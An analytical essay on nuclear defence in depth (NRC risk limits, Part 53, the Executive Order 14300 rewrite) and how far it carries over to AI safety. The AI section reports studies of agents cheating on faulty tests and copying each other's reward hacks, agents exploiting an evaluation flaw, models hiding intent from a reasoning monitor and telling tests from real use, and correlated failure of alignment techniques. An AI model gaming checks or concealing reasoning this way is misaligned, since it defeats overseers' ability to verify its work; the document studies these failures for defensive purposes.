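The main measure of risk is core damage frequency, the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. The limits depend on how much the change would increase this frequency.

| Added core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Normal response of NRC staff |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Consider the change; the increase is very small |
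| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Consider it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Do not consider it |

A second set of limits, ten times stricter throughout, applies to large releases that happen before people nearby can be protected.

Suppose an owner wants to remove the automatic starter from a backup cooling pump and have operators start the pump by hand. The plant figures here are invented. Situations in which this pump is the last means of cooling the core arise once in 10,000 years. The pump fails to start once in 100 demands with the automatic starter and three times in 100 without it. The change adds two core damage accidents per million years, raising the plant's total from 40 to 42. The increase falls in the middle row of the table, and the total is well below the limit of 100. If one in 50 of the added accidents caused a large early release,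 the increase in such releases would be 0.04 per million years, less than half of the strictest limit of 0.1, so the change would pass both numerical tests.

The change could still fail the test of defence in depth. Reviewers apply the guide's seven considerations, which are the balance among the layers, reliance on procedures in place of equipment, redundancy and diversity, common-cause failure, the physical barriers, human error and the intent of the plant's design criteria. This change does not affect the barriers, but it replaces an automatic starter with a human action. If the same crew must also start the other pump by hand, one misreading of the instruments could leave both pumps idle. The estimate of three failures in 100 would not reflect that danger unless the analysts had allowed for errors that affect both pumps. The owner might have to keep the automatic starter on at least one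 of them.

The separate test prevents owners from removing a whole layer of protection just because a calculation is favourable. But it has no numerical threshold, so the outcome depends on judgement, and two competent reviewers could disagree.

### A recommendation that the Commission declined

After Fukushima, a task force of senior NRC staff concluded in July 2011 that the agency's rules for accidents beyond the design basis were a patchwork, added to as new problems came to light. Its first recommendation was a "logical, systematic, and coherent" framework that balanced defence in depth with risk calculations. The task force found no imminent danger in letting plants keep running.

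In December 2013, the staff turned the recommendation into specific proposals, including a policy statement on defence in depth, with criteria for deciding when a plant has enough, and a new regulatory category for events just beyond the design basis. The NRC's commissioners rejected both in May 2014. They told the staff to publish their history of the term instead, which led to the review by Drouin and colleagues. In 2016 the commissioners also decided against a broader risk management policy. The orders on portable equipment went ahead separately, so US plants received new hardware after Fukushima, but the NRC still had no general standard for how much defence in depth is enough.

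### Part 53

The commissioners adopted a definition of defence in depth in 2026, for a new licensing route that Congress had called for in 2019. Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), sets out this route and took effect on 29 April. It is optional and open to commercial reactors of any technology. Every US power reactor now running is licensed under the older Part 50 or Part 52 and stays under those rules.

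Part 53 defines defence in depth as "two or more independent and redundant layers of defense" in a plant's design and operating procedures. The layers must compensate for uncertainties so that safety never depends on one layer alone, however robust. Section 53.250 requires the layers to address uncertainties including those about the state of knowledge, computer models, the performance of barriers, the reliability of equipment and staff, and the effectiveness of programmes such as maintenance. It also bars a safety analysis from relying exclusively on a single engineered design feature, human action or programme.

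The bar applies to three classes of events: those expected at least once in a plant's life, unlikely ones and very unlikely ones. It does not apply to design basis accidents, which have a narrower role in Part 53. Designers use them to decide which equipment needs the strictest treatment and to show that a person at the site boundary would receive no more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) over any two-hour period.

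Section 53.250 is looser than the single failure criterion. Under the older rules, an emergency cooling system must still work if one valve sticks. Under Part 53, a designer may use a system that one stuck valve would disable if something else, such as natural air cooling, also protects the public. The 2024 draft of section 53.250 did not contain the word "exclusively". In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) said it had added the word to match its original intent.

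The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to delete the section as too prescriptive. Other commenters wanted to keep only the general duty to compensate for uncertainty. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, makes a similar criticism of the final rule in *Part 53*. It calls the rule a viable route for new reactors but objects that defence in depth "remains partly deterministic", meaning that part of it applies whatever the calculated risk. The institute argues that, for a reactor that is safe by its physical nature, this requirement can force designers to add layers that complicate the plant without materially changing the risk.

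The NRC replied that the older rules build in defence in depth by prescribing particular barriers and accidents, while Part 53 lets applicants choose much of this. Without an explicit requirement, an applicant could propose a plant with measures to prevent accidents but none to limit them. This is a good answer. The institute also complains that Part 53 has no clear definition of "safe enough", since applicants propose their own risk measures for the NRC to accept. That complaint strengthens the NRC's answer, because without an agreed target, regulators would struggle to tell from a risk calculation alone whether a second layer was unnecessary.

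The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC, thought the section too weak. It wanted the ban to cover design basis accidents too. It also opposed sole reliance on a reactor's inherent characteristics, such as fuel that withstands very high temperatures, unless tests showed them to be at least as reliable as engineered safety features. The NRC refused the first request. On the second, it agreed that there should be limits but did not change the text, citing its general requirements on uncertainty and proof. Those requirements allow proof by analysis, testing, prototypes, operating experience or a combination. A developer could therefore argue that an inherent characteristic is not an "engineered design feature" and that the ban does not apply to it, and it will not be clear how firmly the NRC resists that argument until it reviews the first applications.

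### The rewrite under Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, directing the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Several of the resulting rules were still proposals in the summer of 2026. On 1 May the NRC (2026) proposed a faster licensing route for microreactors and other reactors of comparable risk. On 1 July it proposed to remove the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" while leaving the dose limits unchanged (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026).

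The same day, the NRC released a much larger proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would amend Parts 50, 52 and 53, among others. Public comment closed on 31 August. In a presentation that month, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), NRC staff estimated that the final rule would appear in December 2026. Until the NRC issues it, the changes described below have no legal force.

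One proposed change is to section 50.59, which determines when an owner may alter a plant without asking the NRC first. When the NRC last rewrote the section in 1999, it did not let owners use risk calculations to decide this. Under the proposal, an owner could use them to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or equipment failures. The change would also have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins, and the NRC would need to have accepted the owner's risk model for an earlier application. The test resembles the one in Regulatory Guide 1.174, but the owner would apply it. In the backup pump example above, the owner's engineers could judge whether operators had become too important. Other parts of section 50.59 might still require the owner to ask the NRC first.

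The proposal would also loosen the General Design Criteria. Applicants could depart from a criterion by justifying the departure in the licence application, without requesting a formal exemption. The NRC says it would review the justification as it does now. Separately, sections 50.220 and 52.220 would let applicants replace numerical limits in the older rules with alternatives based on risk or performance. An alternative would have to provide the same level of safety, which is a stricter standard than for an exemption, which need only avoid undue risk.

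The most important change for defence in depth may be a proposal to sort accidents by the likely frequency of the initiating event. Analysts would study the more frequent events with the traditional cautious methods. For rarer, "beyond design basis" events, they could use realistic assumptions and count on all equipment that the event had not disabled, but they would have to examine key uncertainties and cliff-edge effects. The rarest events would need no analysis unless a specific regulation covers them, as one does for a total loss of alternating-current power. The NRC aims to concentrate effort on "credible, realistic risks". The approach is vulnerable to errors in the first estimate of frequency, and TEPCO's planners badly underestimated their hazard. An event wrongly placed in the lowest category would have no layers of defence designed for it, only protection built for other purposes.

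Other provisions affect the outer layers of defence or the quality of every layer. Emergency planning zones could shrink or grow with a reactor's hazard, and developers could build nearer to cities if an assessment of risks and benefits to society supported it. A voluntary quality assurance standard would remove NRC oversight of some suppliers. However, the proposal would tighten at least one requirement. For certified reactor designs, the check on whether a modification needs NRC approval now covers only severe accident features that deal with events outside the reactor vessel. The proposal would extend this check to all severe accident features.

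Supporters argue that the old rules protect against the wrong things at great cost. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" to speed the safe deployment of reactors (NRC, 2026). The agency estimates net savings of $1.86 billion for itself and the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* praises the agency for concentrating on the most significant safety issues. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Nieh also stressed that the new routes are optional and acknowledged that their value would depend on whether NRC staff had the skills to carry them out.

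That last point matters because the proposals replace many fixed requirements with judgements by both owners and the NRC. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a policy group, warned that the revisions must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independent, expert oversight. A separate executive order of February 2025 requires independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit significant rules to the White House for review. Political pressure that weakened the NRC's safety reviews could affect every reactor the agency licenses, so it is a possible common cause of failure that no plant's risk assessment includes.

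## Why writers on AI safety cite nuclear practice, and how far it carries over

Many writers on AI safety recommend defence in depth, and nuclear power is the industry best known for practising it. Some of these writers draw on reactor safety, while others use only the same term, which began in military strategy and is also common in computer security.

### Who borrows from reactors

The closest borrowing is in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. They describe the five levels of INSAG-10 and take three principles from nuclear practice: independence, diversity and redundancy. They argue that industries tend to adopt layers of defence when failure is costly, the technology is complex and the dangers are uncertain, and that advanced AI fits this description. But they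 judge nuclear power "not a good model to copy directly", because reactors come in a few well-studied designs and their accidents follow a typical course, while AI systems can fail in many more ways. They prefer cybersecurity as a model because its systems and threats also change quickly and its defenders face deliberate attackers.

Alexey Turchin's *The map of “Levels of defence” in AI safety* starts with a nuclear bomb that fell from a B-52 when the aircraft broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. It then turns to reactors, with their control rods, containment buildings and exclusion zones. According to Ee and colleagues, the bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall defeated three of them. Both works cite the accident to show the value of layers, but it is equally an example of common-cause failure. Luke Muehlhauser, who writes on AI governance, cites three INSAG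 reports, but only in a list of about 20 fields that use layers, from chemical plants to surgery.

Other works draw little on nuclear practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research backed by 33 governments, recommends several independent and overlapping layers but illustrates them with vaccines, masks and hand-washing. It adds that such methods are unlikely to be enough on their own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of software, such as a model trained to refuse harmful requests with filters on its inputs and outputs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses defence in depth to organise a research agenda. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper cites the idea when discussing misuse, and OpenAI lists it as a core principle, as Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment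 Strategies from a Risk Perspective*.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, takes the term "defence in depth" from nuclear security, which protects plants and materials against thieves and saboteurs. Because nuclear security is designed to stop intelligent opponents, it may be a better model for some AI risks than reactor safety is.

### The argument for layers

The main argument is that no known AI safeguard is reliable enough to use alone. Bengio and colleagues report that developers still cannot fully prevent their models from helping with even well-known and plainly harmful requests. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high. Other safeguards also have weaknesses. Human supervisors, for instance, tend to trust an AI system too much and often cannot keep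 up with it.

Nuclear engineers also assume that prevention will sometimes fail and that they will need to respond to an incident, which is why reactors have Levels 4 and 5. Ee and colleagues examined the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 and found gaps in risk management culture, in reviews before release, and in monitoring and incident response after release.

A third attraction of nuclear practice is that a reactor's owner has to convince an outside regulator that the plant is safe. Developers in aviation and medical devices must likewise present a safety case, a documented argument that a product stays within set limits of risk. AI companies have mostly set their own rules. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks typically lack the numerical risk limits used in nuclear power, and no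 standardised external audits existed to check whether companies followed them. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have made some of these practices compulsory, but neither requires a company to get a licence before releasing a model.

The table below matches the five levels with AI measures. It is only an illustration, since AI developers have no agreed set of levels.

| Level | Nearest AI measures | Quality of the match |
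|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent failures | Removing dangerous material from training data; training models to refuse harmful requests | Partial: developers cannot calculate a safety margin as engineers can for a pipe |
| 2. Detect and control abnormal operation | Filters, monitors, human approval of actions | Fairly good, if the monitor does not share the model's flaws |
| 3. Control design basis accidents | Sandboxing, which limits what a system can reach; automatic shutdown | Weak: developers have no agreed list of accidents to design for |
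| 4. Control severe accidents | Withdrawing a model; cutting off its access to other systems | None once outsiders hold a copy of the model |
| 5. Limit harm off site | Incident reports; warnings to those affected; stronger public defences | Partial: the harm has no fixed location |

The gap at Level 3 is serious because the design basis determines what a reactor's safety systems must be able to do. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in safety-critical computer systems, think it may be difficult to draw up an adequate set of design basis events for AI. A design basis can be wrong even for a single, familiar hazard, as it was when Fukushima's owner chose too low a figure for tsunami height.

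At Level 4, AI has no equivalent of the containment building. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who obtains them can run the model. A developer cannot recall weights that have been published or stolen.

### Techniques that fail together

A set of layers is only as good as its independence, and Dung and Mai, a philosopher and a machine-learning researcher, examined how independent AI safety techniques are. They considered alignment techniques, which are ways of training or designing an AI system so that it does not cause harm. They set aside monitoring, safety testing and governance, and chose seven influential examples from four families:

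- **Learning from feedback.** With human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. With AI feedback, another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Scalable oversight**, which is meant to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for AI helpers, and developers then train a better model on the combined result.
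- **Interpretability.** Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them.
- **Safety by design.** Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own.

Dung and Mai then drew on the research literature and their own analysis to list seven conditions that might cause many techniques to fail at once. For each of the 49 pairs of technique and condition, they judged by argument whether the condition would create a non-negligible chance of the technique failing.

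| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers refuse to accept the extra cost or weaker performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
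| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

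These entries follow Dung and Mai's summary table, but their text is less favourable in places. They write that deception and collusion could also defeat iterated amplification, and that very high capabilities could defeat Scientist AI.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but all three fail under five of the seven conditions. By this reckoning, adding AI feedback to human feedback gives no extra protection, because AI feedback works under only one of the conditions and human feedback works under that one too. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition defeats both. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system trained with debate, so nobody can say whether the combination works. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the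 conditions, but private companies are unlikely to pay for them, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop such techniques.

They use a simple calculation to show why shared failures matter. One technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, their failures are independent, and any one technique is enough for safety, all ten fail with probability 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, the risk is 0.1, ten times the risk with the single technique. Between these extremes, even a rare shared cause would account for most of the risk, as it does with reactor safeguards.

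Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on today's cheap techniques is very risky. They say companies should develop and deploy potentially dangerous systems more cautiously if the techniques' failures are strongly correlated. They also want researchers to favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, often even over more reliable techniques that fail when the others do.

An analysis like this can identify shared weaknesses, but without measured failure rates it cannot show how much they matter. Two techniques vulnerable to deception need not fail on the same occasion. The seven conditions are not equally likely, and some may never arise. Dung and Mai call their work exploratory and expect evidence to change it. Like the IAEA's objective trees, the analysis shows reviewers what to look for but does not measure safety. It is enough to rebut a developer who assumes that ten techniques make ten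 independent layers.

In INSAG's terms, all seven techniques also belong mainly to Level 1. Most of them would shape the same model, so combining them is more like taking several precautions with one reactor pressure vessel than adding pumps. A developer who used all seven would still need Levels 2 to 5.

### Layers that influence one another

Reactor physics is well understood, and operators have decades of failure records for pumps and valves. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody yet understands in detail how a learned model works. Developers therefore have to test it from the outside, by trying many inputs or having people attack it, and such tests give very low confidence. In aviation, engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.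 Even with 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 34 years, and AI developers replace their models far sooner.

More common failures are easy to count, but the count may hold only under the test conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) demonstrated this in November with 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model.

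Working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. As a rough illustration, two independent agents that each cheat 7% of the time would both cheat about once in 200 runs. If the second sees the first one's accepted cheat and follows it 94% of the time, both cheat about once in 15 runs. Counting the two agents as independent checks would underestimate the risk of joint failure more than tenfold.

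Cheating spread even when it was detected. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. The shared record carried the fault from one agent to the next, much as shared ventilation pipes carried hydrogen between units at Fukushima. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

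The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem. The cheating also did not always persist, since all 3055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Models behaved differently too. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. That is some support for diversity, although Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

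An experiment at Google DeepMind produced a similar result without a planted cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes how 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. One agent found a flaw in the system that evaluated solutions, and the exploit spread through a shared library of accepted work. Within 85 minutes of the start, the agents had apparently "solved" all 34 remaining problems, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Other agents objected without human prompting. The agents had a tool for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

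AI systems may also respond to the safeguards themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, whereas a pump behaves the same whether or not an inspector is testing it. In a 2025 experiment that Vaid cites, Baker and colleagues used a monitor that could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent, which made the monitor less useful as a separate layer of defence.

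Turchin is the most pessimistic about the outer layers. His map assigns most of the protection to the first level, alignment, and progressively less to each later one, because a self-improving AI would become more powerful after breaking through each level. Delay would therefore help the AI, whereas in a reactor it generally helps the operators because decay heat falls after shutdown. The scenario depends on an assumption about self-improvement, and the probabilities on the map are personal estimates. If the assumption is correct, measures at Levels 4 and 5 would be much less useful than they are at a power station.

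### What critical-systems engineers would keep

Bloomfield and Rushby still think that AI developers should adopt defence in depth. None of the company and national safety frameworks they examined in 2024 mentioned it, and they compared the usual remedy, adjusting the model itself, to a fox guarding a henhouse. Their main proposal is a guard, a relatively simple and thoroughly checked device that keeps a system within safe limits. Reactor protection systems work this way, tracking a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, without needing a detailed picture of the core. A guard could therefore partly compensate for not knowing what happens inside an AI model.

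Guards suit tasks where checking a result is easier than producing it. One of Dung and Mai's seven conditions is that checking is no easier, so a guard could fail on the same tasks as human feedback and debate. A guard would be most reliable where the limit is easy to state, such as a ban on sending money or accessing certain computers.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend running a second, independently developed system and comparing the results. They have little doubt that this improves reliability overall, but they warn that engineers cannot assume the two systems will fail independently and will find it very hard to say how much the second one helps in a given case.

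Vaid's experiments also show that partly independent layers can still be worth having. In teams with one cheater, whose work carried no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from an honest teammate, and two did after two warnings. The same model wrote and received the warnings, so they were hardly an independent safeguard. Their timing also mattered. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had not. This fits INSAG's preference for acting before a fault has developed.

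Defenders of the comparison can add that nuclear engineers were also slow to deal with shared failures. The AEC's 1971 design criteria had no requirements for common-cause failures, and 40 years later one flood disabled nearly all of Fukushima's generators. That makes it unfair to expect AI developers to have solved the problem already. They may find it harder to learn from accidents, though, because nuclear plants changed slowly while the industry learned, and a lesson from one AI model may not apply to the next.

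The institutional parts of nuclear practice depend less on physics. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four areas: early control of new technologies, rivalry between states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Writers in the last area, a fairly recent one, recommend setting risk limits in advance, giving one outside body a clear mandate, building a safety culture and deciding beforehand which incidents developers must report. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it shows what to avoid.

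Incident reporting is one nuclear practice that carries over to AI. At both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the staff never learned the lessons of an earlier event at a similar plant. The agents in DeepMind's experiment had a channel for reporting trouble, but no one was assigned to read it. An AI company could fix that fault without knowing any failure rates or understanding how its models work internally.
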